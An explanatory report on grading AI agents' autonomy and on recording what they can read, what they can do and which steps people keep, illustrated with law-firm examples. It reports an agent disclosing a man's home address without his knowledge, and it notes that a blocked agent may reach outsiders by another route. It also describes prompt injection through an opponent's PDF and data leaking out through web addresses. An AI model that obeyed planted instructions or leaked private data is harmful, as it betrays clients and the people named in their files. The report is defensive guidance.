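# Levels of AI autonomy and the steps left to people, with examples from legal work

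## What AI autonomy is and why it is graded

AI autonomy is the extent to which an AI tool works, by design, without its user's involvement. A chat window that answers one question and then waits has little autonomy. An agent, which is an AI tool that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, can have a lot. Some agents search databases, edit files and send messages for hours before anyone looks at the result. Researchers, companies and governments now grade AI tools by their autonomy, much as the car industry grades automated driving. Such scales date back to at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up one with ten levels for undersea machines that people operate remotely.

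Calling a product an "agent" does not show how independent it is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes finishing a task independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model directing its own steps. Lassiter and Bent link this lack of agreement to a problem that Shome and colleagues observed among people using agents. Some participants misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type an instruction at all because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

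### How an agent works

At the centre of an agent sits a language model, a program that produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email. It can only write a request for one of these operations, and other software carries the request out. Each such operation is a connected function (programmers call it a "tool"). Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

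1. The software sends the model the user's request, with standing instructions and a list of the connected functions.
2. The model replies with text, with a request to call one or more functions, or with both.
3. The software runs each call and collects the results.
4. The results go back to the model, which replies again, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model replies without requesting a call, the cycle ends and the user receives the answer.

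In Anthropic's worked example, an agent has to repair a program whose tests fail. It runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent reports back to the user, who typed one sentence and did nothing else. Unlike in a fixed script, each step depended on the result of the one before, so nobody could have written out the sequence in advance. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle in a rival product, where the model receives the whole history of calls and results on every pass.

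A cycle can also stop early. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the guide to another kit for building agents, lists outside cancellation as one reason, and Anthropic lets programmers cap the number of passes or the money spent. The agent may stop to ask its user a question, or the software may hold a call until a person approves it. Holding a call creates a checkpoint, a point where the work waits for someone to approve or correct it.

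When the software refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a law firm blocks the email function but leaves the agent a web browser, the agent may therefore still be able to contact people outside the firm. In a long session, the software also replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions such as "Do not contact the witness". A software rule that blocks the tool call still applies even if the summary omits the instruction.

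Legal research runs on the same cycle. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five tools: web search, case-law search, page reading, retrieval of passages from documents already collected, and submission of an answer. One question concerned a Virginia haulage company that had leased two refrigerated trailers. Both broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company wanted to know whether it could stop paying the lessor. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked from question to answer without human involvement, making 38 tool calls. It searched to frame the issue, read the controlling provisions and decisions, pulled out passages and submitted one answer. All eight authorities it cited were genuine. The lawyers who wrote the question required twelve points, however, and the answer missed one, so it counted as a failure.

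That model answered 42.9% of the test's 413 questions fully correctly with its connected functions and 8.7% without them. It was the best of thirteen models released between February and June 2026. The model without functions also had to answer in a single reply, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from reading the law and how much from being able to go back and look again. It does show that the quality of an AI tool depends on more than the model.

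### Autonomy, capability and the capacity to act

People may call an AI tool "powerful" because it does good work, because it can reach many systems, or because it runs without supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes these properties as capability, agency and autonomy. Capability is how well the tool performs a task. Agency is its capacity to act, which depends on the functions connected to it. Autonomy is how far its designers let it operate without its user.

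They illustrate this with two agents. One has only a calculator, so its capacity to act is low, but its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. The other can call many functions but keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues, so it has a greater capacity to act but less autonomy. A law office might use both a program that computes filing deadlines for every new case unattended and a research assistant that can open client files and send email but asks first. Neither is clearly safer. An error in the deadline program could spread through hundreds of cases before anyone noticed, while the assistant could do damage if a user carelessly approved a single action.

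Feng and colleagues then vary only the user's role. In their example, a user asks the same model, with the same functions and on the same computer, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. In a more autonomous version, the agent writes the plan and consults the user on which literature to pursue. Their five levels, which run from the user as operator to the user as observer, are based only on the user's role. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability.

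That example is only an illustration, but companies do make such decisions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who all work at ExxonMobil, describes two of the company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job from a single instruction, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data further along. The other helps engineers who face some 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo the choice once a crew has installed equipment of the wrong size down a well. Both systems run one level below what they are technically able to do. Zheng and colleagues compare this with staff who could do a task alone but must still ask for approval.

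The two accounts differ on simple tools. Zheng and colleagues limit a system's autonomy according to its capability, and an agent in their lowest capability grade may run only when a person calls it. The unattended calculator would seem to break that rule. Feng and colleagues see no problem with it, since a limited agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. Zheng and colleagues concede in passing that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with their limit. Feng and colleagues' looser view seems to fit legal work better, because much of what an office would happily leave unattended is narrow and dull.

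Usage data also suggest that an AI's autonomy depends on more than its capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth, but if capability alone determined autonomy, each new model should have produced a jump.

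In the same study, Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together shape how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Newer users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they were still watching its work. The model itself stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures come from one company's product, and mostly from programming, where running the code quickly shows whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Even so, the grade that matters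 to any office is that of the tool as its own staff have set it up, which may differ from the grade the vendor advertises.

### Three kinds of legal work

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question, and missing one exception can reverse the conclusion. Drozdov and colleagues break it into locating the controlling authority, verifying that it is still good law, reconciling conflicting statutes and cases, and writing an answer based on these sources.

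Document review is a stage in lawsuits. Under Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which appears in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, each side may obtain material from the other if it is relevant, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. Privilege protects, for example, confidential advice from a lawyer to a client. Before handing anything over, a legal team therefore sorts its client's documents by relevance and privilege. *What Is Document Review for eDiscovery*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes this stage as often the most laborious and expensive of the process.

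Case preparation here means the work from the first client interview to the filing of papers in court. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists duties that cover most of it, namely gathering facts, scheduling interviews with clients and witnesses, obtaining formal statements, and drafting and filing documents. In a US federal civil case, the first filing is the complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the plaintiff's injury and how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction, and asks for a remedy.

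An AI tool can go wrong in different ways in legal research, review and preparation. In research it mostly reads, and a mistake does no harm until somebody relies on the answer. In review, a mistake can put a confidential letter in an opponent's hands. Preparation involves telephone calls, signed statements and court filings, each of which immediately changes another person's position.

### What a grade is for

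A buyer needs to know what to supervise. Someone has to be available to answer if a tool asks before sending each letter, or to read the letters afterwards if it doesn't. Product descriptions may not make clear which kind of supervision a tool needs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents across six categories of information, including autonomy and control, because its compilers found that several basic questions about such systems had no clear answers.

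Regulators use grades of autonomy to decide how much to require of each party. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tells organisations that the risk of an agent's actions depends on their scope, whether they can be reversed and the agent's level of autonomy. It suggests limiting the functions and outside systems an agent can reach. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), adds that people tend to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, also uses grades. It adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones.

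Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It says such a rule creates friction without necessarily making anything safer, and that a better test is whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, though the argument does not depend on who makes it. In law there is less choice about which steps to leave to people, because professional rules reserve some for lawyers however good the tool becomes.

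The intended grade of autonomy determines what a designer needs to build. A tool that leaves decisions to its user needs to hold drafts until the user approves them, with approval screens that show what is being approved. A tool that works alone needs its limits written down before it starts, because Zheng and colleagues observe that failures tend to come from the design rather than from mistakes in execution once nobody supervises the steps.

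AI tools with the same grade of autonomy can still differ in what they can read and do. Two research assistants may stop for approval at the same points, while one reads only published court decisions and the other reads every file the firm holds. A third may stop just as often and also be able to file papers with a court. Anyone deciding how far to trust an AI tool with legal work needs to know what it can read, what it can do, and which steps stay with people.

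## Recording what a tool can read and what it can do

The first task is to list the tool's connected functions as the firm has set them up, one per line. Each line records what the function reads, whose login it uses, what it changes, who would receive the result, and whether the firm could undo the action.

### A grid for access and actions

The grid below sorts the entries in such an inventory into grades. It is a working aid, not an established standard, so an office can split or rename the rows to suit its systems.

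| Access, from narrow to broad | What the tool can read |
|---|---|
| Typed prompt | Only what the user types |
| Uploaded files | Documents that the user picks for the task |
| One matter's file | Everything the firm holds on one client's case |
| All the firm's systems | Every matter, plus email, calendars and accounts |
| Open web | Pages that anyone may have written |

| Actions, by consequence | Example | Undoing it |
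|---|---|---|
| None | Answers a question on screen | Nothing to undo |
| Drafting | Saves a letter for a lawyer to send | Delete the draft |
| Reversible change inside the firm | Relabels a document | Restore the old label |
| Message or filing that leaves the firm | Emails a witness, files a motion | The firm can correct it but cannot make anyone unread it |

A broader access grade does not always include the narrower ones. A tool may be able to search the open web but not open any client files, so it is safer to tick every row that applies than to record only the broadest. The rows also carry different risks. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, treats access to sensitive data as a factor that makes a failure more severe. Exposure to outside systems can also make a failure more likely, because strangers can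 plant instructions in what the agent reads.

The test for an action is whether the firm can undo it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails outside parties. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract. Actions inside the firm can also be irreversible, so permanently deleting the only copy of a document belongs in the bottom row with the filings.

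Some changes that look internal also reach outsiders. Moving an appointment may automatically send the client a new invitation, and a file saved to a shared folder may appear on the client's portal. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, lists chat messages and database updates among the outward channels that are easy to miss.

Dayos, an automation software company described in IMDA's guidance, built its system for handling staff requests for IT help around this test. It first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the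 remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos also puts requests for access in the first group, as fully reversible. This is questionable, because the company can withdraw a permission but cannot take back what the person read in the meantime. Most of what a law firm has to protect is information, so it should ask separately whether it can restore the record and whether it can undo the effect.

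### What developers connect to their agents

The best public evidence on what agents can do comes from a count of the functions developers have published for them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined functions published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting functions to agents. Developers publish these functions in packages called MCP servers. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, began with 73,338 possible packages from two public sites and kept 19,388 after checks. Those packages contained 177,436 functions, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

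Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort the functions by their direct effect. Perception functions read data, for example by searching the internet or a database. Reasoning functions analyse it, as a calculator does. Action functions change something outside the agent, and they range from editing a file to sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning also classified samples, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

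About half of the published functions only read, and 36% act. But the share of downloads that went to action functions rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months, mostly because developers adopted functions that operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among packages from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

A chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary for general readers, gives a different starting figure, 24%. The paper uses 27% throughout, as does Stein's abstract on the institute's website. Some of the summary's other figures stop in January 2026, a month before the paper's, so the summary may use an earlier version of the data.

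The 65% is based on installations, so it doesn't measure the share of agents' work that consists of actions. Stein could match only 3,854 of the packages to download records, and those records don't show whether an agent called the functions after installation. The study counts each installation as one use of every function in the package. If a package has one search function and nine editing functions, each installation adds nine action uses, even if the agent only ever searches.

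The records also leave out much ordinary use, including stored copies, functions that run on a remote server, and the ready-made connectors that chat products offer their customers. Most law offices would probably use those connectors. Software and IT packages account for 90% of the downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The study supports the narrower claim that developers increasingly install functions that can change things, but it offers little evidence about law firms.

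The category of action is also too coarse for an inventory, because it groups correcting a typo with making a payment. Stein suggests that future work should separate actions by reversibility and consequence, among other things, and the grid is meant to do this.

Functions that control a browser are harder to grade than functions that only look up a case, because they can both read a court's website and fill in the form that files a document there. Functions of this general kind grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved the ability to act. A browser function belongs in the broadest access row and the bottom action row unless the firm restricts which sites it can visit and what it can submit.

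### Limits that a firm sets before use

Under Singapore's framework, organisations limit what an agent can access and do before it starts work. IMDA launched the framework on 22 January 2026 and replaced it with version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI lists limits on an agent's autonomy, and on its access to functions and data, under the first of the framework's four parts. The other parts cover human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. The January text, summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), already described limits on autonomy and access as the primary defence against harmful actions. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic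 AI*.

Like Feng and colleagues, IMDA treats an agent's range of actions separately from its autonomy, and it recommends limits on both. They are fairly concrete:

- On data and functions, an agent gets the minimum its task requires. A programming assistant that already has up-to-date manuals may not need a web search.
- On autonomy, the organisation can write out a procedure for the agent to follow, so that the agent does not plan every step itself.
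- On the reach of a failure, the organisation needs a way to take the agent offline, and can run risky work in an isolated environment.

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to written instructions.

A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, can help pay the whole staff without being able to disclose what anyone earns. Each month the head of human resources issues an authorisation that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or account numbers. Secure hardware holds the real data, does the calculations and blocks anything outside the authorisation. This is Terminal 3's description of its own product, so it shows that such limits are feasible, but not how much harm they prevent.

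A minister said in October that Singapore's government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A week later, IMDA released a test kit that checks which functions an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). An office can do a smaller version of this check by comparing the agent's activity log with the inventory.

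### Two tools with the same score

A hypothetical law firm uses two AI tools. The first, a research assistant, searches all the firm's files and a licensed database of court decisions, and saves draft memos, but cannot send anything. The second, an intake agent on the firm's website, reads what a prospective client types and uploads, opens a record of the inquiry, and emails the person to confirm receipt or ask for missing documents. It cannot read any other files.

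| | Research assistant | Intake agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded files | Yes | Yes |
| One matter's file | Yes | No |
| All the firm's systems | Yes | No |
| Open web | No | No |
| Drafting | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible change inside the firm | No | Yes |
| Message or filing that leaves the firm | No | Yes |

Combining access and actions into a single number can give very different tools the same score. Suppose the access rows score 1 to 5 and the action rows 1 to 4, and each tool's total is its highest access score plus its highest action score. The research assistant scores 4 for access and 2 for actions, and the intake agent scores 2 and 4, so both total 6. A simple search tool that reads the open web, has no information about the firm and changes nothing also totals 6.

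The two tools fail differently, so they need different safeguards. The research assistant might copy one client's settlement strategy into a memo for another client. The firm can prevent that by restricting each search to one matter. Requiring approval for outgoing emails would not help, because the assistant sends none. The intake agent might tell a caller that the firm has taken the case when it hasn't, and the caller might stop looking for a lawyer until it is too late to sue. Fixed wording for the agent's messages would help, as would a checkpoint before they go out, but tighter file permissions would not.

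### Broad access with a way out

Suppose the vendor now gives the research assistant an email function. Its score rises only from 6 to 8, but a single mistaken call could now email any document in the firm to a stranger. Before the change, the tool's errors stayed in the office until a lawyer sent them on.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to send information out in one agent. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as a single run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document, a technique known as prompt injection. Law firms are unusually exposed because their files contain many documents written by their opponents. A PDF from the other side could contain invisible text telling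 the assistant to email the client's settlement notes to a certain address. The assistant might send the notes if it has a way to communicate outside the firm, and otherwise might only produce a strange memo.

Tests suggest that the danger is real. IMDA reports that it, two other Singaporean agencies and Google tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The testers had a malicious chatbot tell an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did so.

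An agent that has private information and a way to pass it on can also leak it without an attacker. Chee reports that Meta's Muse agent gave out the home address of a man in Canada who was selling something online, and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without his knowledge.

Web access can complete the same combination. When an agent requests a page, the address can contain text from a client's file, which whoever runs the site can then read. SC Media gives the example of an embedded image that leaks data through its address. Letting the research assistant open any web page would therefore expose it to strangers' text and give it a way to send data out, although the change would appear on the grid only under access.

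The intake agent already reads strangers' text and sends email. It is reasonably safe because it has so little to disclose. If the firm connected it to the list of all current clients, it could check for conflicts of interest before anyone spent time on an inquiry, but a stranger could try to trick it into revealing whom the firm represents. It would be safer for the agent to pass the prospective client's name to a member of staff, who runs the check on a system the agent cannot read.

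Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's guidance, splits the work in a similar way. Its 26 internal agents can read as much company information as possible. When it built an agent to talk to outsiders, it gave that agent a separate, selected set of information, and employees vet the outsiders' messages before the agent sees them. The vetting takes a lot of labour, and the company expects to drop it as the agent improves. The separate set of information takes less work to maintain and still limits what the agent could disclose.

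### Where inventories go wrong

An agent often runs under the login of whoever started it and can open everything that person can. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That limit can be very high in a law firm, where a managing partner may be able to open every file but an agent drafting one letter for that partner needs access to only one matter. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, with permissions that expire after a set time or session. It also acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. A shared assistant may then show a trainee material that only a partner should see.

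A tool's access to several clients' matters can go unnoticed for longer, because the tool seems to work well. Searching all the firm's files gives fuller answers than searching one file, but some of those answers may draw on another client's secrets, which lawyers have a duty to keep. Memory that persists between sessions can cause the same problem even when each search stays within one matter.

A firm can test whether a tool reveals information that a user isn't permitted to see. IMDA describes a trial at City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, in which a consultancy used seven accounts with different permissions across four areas of the business. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly, over several questions. For instance, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The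 testers then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. A law firm could log in as a member of one client's team and ask indirectly about another client's settlement.

Even a careful inventory goes out of date when a vendor adds a function. An update that adds "send" to a drafting assistant, for example, would be easy to overlook. Stein counted roughly 4,900 public functions in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, but did not track changes within individual packages, so the study cannot show how often existing products gain new functions.

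IMDA lists changes to functions among the events that should trigger a review. Blocking every function that is not on the inventory is safer still. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, took a similar approach when it introduced programming agents in October 2025. At first it allowed only the agents' built-in abilities and no MCP packages. It then began to let developers connect to packages on an approved list. If a product cannot block unlisted functions, somebody has to compare its functions with the inventory after every update.

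## Counting the steps that stay with people

A list of an AI tool's functions shows what it could do, but not how much of a particular job it takes over. An agent that can draft and send email might handle one step of a job or nearly all of them. To find out, an office can list the job's execution steps and record who is responsible for each. An execution step is a unit of work that someone or something must carry out, check or approve.

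### Making a step table

The list of steps should start from how people do the job now. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares agents with human workers by converting both groups' activity into one format, and it warns that an agent can meet a test's grading criteria and still omit critical steps. For example, a paralegal about to send a letter demanding payment may glance at the client's bank account to see whether the money arrived that morning. An agent can skip this check without anyone noticing if nobody has written it down.

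A new row should begin wherever the work passes to someone else, calls for a choice or becomes harder to undo. Drafting a letter and sending it are therefore separate steps, even if an agent does both in a few seconds. Each row then answers four questions:

- Who starts the step? It may be a person, or the step may begin on a schedule or when a document arrives.
- Who does it? The answer may be a person, an agent or an ordinary program that follows fixed rules.
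- Who checks the result, and does the check come before or after it takes effect?
- Who can stop the step, and how long do they have?

The person who does a step may not have decided that it was needed. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) classifies office systems by who carries out an activity and by who directs the process. For example, an agent might direct the process by deciding that a case needs a statement from a neighbour and assigning the interview to a paralegal.

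Checking and stopping also come apart. Here are three ways to handle one small step, emailing a client a reminder of an appointment:

| Arrangement | Starts | Does | Checks | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary alone | Secretary | Secretary | Nobody | Secretary, until it goes out |
| Agent with approval | Calendar | Agent | Secretary, before it goes out | Secretary, by refusing approval |
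| Agent alone | Calendar | Agent | Office manager, from a monthly sample | Office manager, by switching the agent off |

The agent does the step in both of the last two arrangements. The secretary can catch a wrong date before the client sees it, but the office manager may find it three weeks after the client came in on the wrong day.

Counting checks as steps can inflate the total, so the office needs a rule. A simple one is to give a check its own row only if it is a checkpoint, and to leave checks that happen afterwards in the "checks" column.

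### The four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Sheridan had co-written the ten-level scale of 1978. The newer model divides a job into four stages, each of which can have its own degree of automation. For a law firm that receives notices from a court, they might look like this:

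1. **Gathering information:** collecting every notice about the firm's cases.
2. **Analysing it:** working out what each notice requires, and by when.
3. **Choosing:** deciding whether to comply, object or ask for more time.
4. **Acting:** filing the response.

One firm's tool might collect and analyse every notice on its own and leave the rest to lawyers. At another firm, lawyers might read the notices and decide to ask for more time, then have a tool complete and file the form. Both tools are highly automated at some stages and do nothing at others, so a single grade for either would not show what its users have to do.

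The stages can differ so much because they require different things of a tool. Gathering information requires access to it, while acting requires functions that change something. A tool can be very good at finding documents but poor at judging which argument will persuade a court. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a lawyer can still correct a bad summary before anything leaves the office.

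*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) proposes a similar breakdown for older people who look up health information. When selecting sources, an agent with little autonomy searches where the person tells it to, while one with more autonomy picks sources based on past searches. When digesting the results, an agent with little autonomy just lists the top ones, while one with more autonomy combines them and highlights what it expects to interest the person. The proposal is untested, but it applies easily to legal research, where a lawyer might insist on choosing the databases but be happy to let an agent summarise what they contain.

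An older experiment suggests that it matters which stage a firm automates. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports on thirty people who performed a simulated control task. The task consisted of monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and the experiment varied which of these steps the person did and which the computer did. As long as the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the chosen option. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the options themselves recovered less well. Results were also worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

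The experiment used a simulated control task, which is very different from legal work. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The experiment still gives a firm reason to ask, before it hands a stage of work to an AI tool, whether its staff could take over that stage if the tool failed.

### Eight steps or three

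Suppose a client's customer hasn't paid for delivered goods, and the client asks its law firm to write and demand the money. The firm's AI agent has two settings. People do eight of the job's twelve steps in the assisting setting and three in the delegated setting.

| Step | Stage | Assisting | Delegated | What the step decides | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the contract, invoices and emails | Gathering | Agent | Agent | Which facts everyone relies on | Yes, if someone notices a gap |
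| 2. Find the customer's legal name and address | Gathering | Person | Agent | Who receives the demand | Until the letter goes out |
| 3. Check whether the customer has paid | Gathering | Person | Agent | Whether a debt exists | Until the letter goes out |
| 4. Calculate the debt with interest | Analysing | Agent | Agent | The most the client can claim | Until the letter goes out |
| 5. Work out the last date for suing | Analysing | Person | Agent | How long the client can wait | Only until that date |
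| 6. List the customer's likely defences | Analysing | Person | Agent | How strong the claim looks | Until the letter goes out |
| 7. Decide how much to demand | Choosing | Person | Person | What the client gives up | Hard once the customer has read it |
| 8. Decide whether to threaten a lawsuit | Choosing | Person | Person | Whether the dispute escalates | Hard once the customer has read it |
| 9. Draft the letter | Acting | Agent | Agent | The wording | Yes |
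| 10. Approve the letter | Choosing | Person | Person | Whether the firm stands behind it | Until the letter goes out |
| 11. Send it | Acting | Person | Agent | Nothing, if the text is the approved one | No |
| 12. File a copy and set a reminder | Acting | Agent | Agent | When someone next looks at the case | Yes |

The count falls from eight to three, but people keep more control than that drop suggests because the three remaining steps include all the choices. A person still sets the sum, decides whether to threaten a lawsuit and approves the final text. The firm has handed the agent the step that can't be undone, sending the text, but the agent can send only what a lawyer has approved.

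A different setting could also leave three steps with people and be far more dangerous. People might collect the documents, look up the address and file the copy, while the agent picked the sum, made the threat and sent the letter without anyone reading it. A vendor could truthfully describe both products as leaving three of the twelve steps to the user. Readers therefore need the last two columns as well as the count.

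People who keep the choices can still make them badly. Suppose the agent overlooks an email in which the client agreed to accept half the money. The lawyer then demands the full amount, and nothing in the draft suggests a problem. In the delegated setting, people do none of the six steps that gather and analyse the facts, so their decisions depend on work that they haven't seen. The "checks" column matters most for these steps. If a lawyer opens the original emails before setting the sum, the count doesn't include that check.

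Step 5 is the most likely to cause trouble, although it looks like a routine calculation and an error in it does no immediate harm. If the agent puts the last date for suing a month too late, the client may lose the whole claim while waiting for a reply. A checkpoint there would be sensible even in the delegated setting. People would then do four of the thirteen steps.

The total also depends on how finely someone has divided the job. If the firm split the drafting into five rows, the table would have sixteen, and people's share in the delegated setting would drop from 25% to about 19% without any change in who does what. Readers can therefore use the count to compare two settings of the same table, but not to compare tables from different vendors.

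### What people leave to agents in practice

Counting steps and counting decisions also give different results in real use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent, so a raw count gives the person about 4 steps and the agent about 40.

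Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

A low count of human steps can be a sign of the user's skill. Each prompt led to about twelve actions when the user seemed expert in the subject, and five when the user seemed a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. These comparisons account for differences in the kind and value of the work, but the expertise ratings and the judgments of success came from the same transcripts.

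Anthropic's February study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, has more data on checking and stopping, drawn from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. For agents that customers build on its models, Anthropic could see only isolated function calls, so it took a random sample of 998,481 and had Claude classify each one.

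The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, although the longest run past 45 minutes. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each action, and they also interrupt it more. In a step table, these users would move from the "checks" column to the "can stop it" column. Finding out how many errors they catch takes an experiment, because neither habit shows this.

Users often seem to interrupt the agent for reasons other than catching errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. When the agent stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to get approval for an action in only 11% of cases.

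A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls by the customers' agents, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no person involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled work as involving a person when it did not. For example, when an agent is screening a customer's message, the message can look like a person's instructions to the agent. The figure also misses any review that happens later in the customer's own system, where Anthropic cannot see it, and this makes the figure too low.

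The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, although some may have been tests rather than real actions. It is a share of calls, not of jobs. An agent that edits a document 99 times and then emails it to the other side makes only one irreversible call in a hundred, but the job ends with an action nobody can undo. Jobs with many small edits, which are common in programming, lower the percentage.

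Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls. All the calls went to one provider's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for law. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many irreversible steps a law firm's agents take.

### How much human involvement a task needs

Usage data show what people leave to agents, but not how much human involvement the work requires. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, put that question to workers and to AI experts. For the answers they devised the Human Agency Scale, on which a higher level means more work for people:

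| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best work |
| H3 | Agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The agent cannot complete the task successfully without human input |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not a better one. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and each worker rated only tasks they had done before. Another 52 people who had built or researched agents rated the same tasks.

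The two groups chose the same level for 26.9% of the tasks. The workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5%, and the experts chose more for about a quarter. H3, the equal partnership, was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

Lawyers most often chose H3 for their tasks, while the experts most often chose H2, and the gap between their ratings was the tenth largest of any occupation. This is weak evidence, because the survey required at least ten workers per occupation and the lawyers barely met that minimum. It also doesn't show which parts of a lawyer's work the two groups disagreed about.

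When asked separately how much they would want an AI to do a task completely, court clerks gave 4.33 out of 5 to telling parties when to appear in court. That puts it among the twenty tasks that workers most wanted to automate. The work is no doubt repetitive, but a person who receives the wrong date could miss a hearing. Although workers' preferences are a good way to identify tedious steps, they are a poor guide to which steps can do lasting harm.

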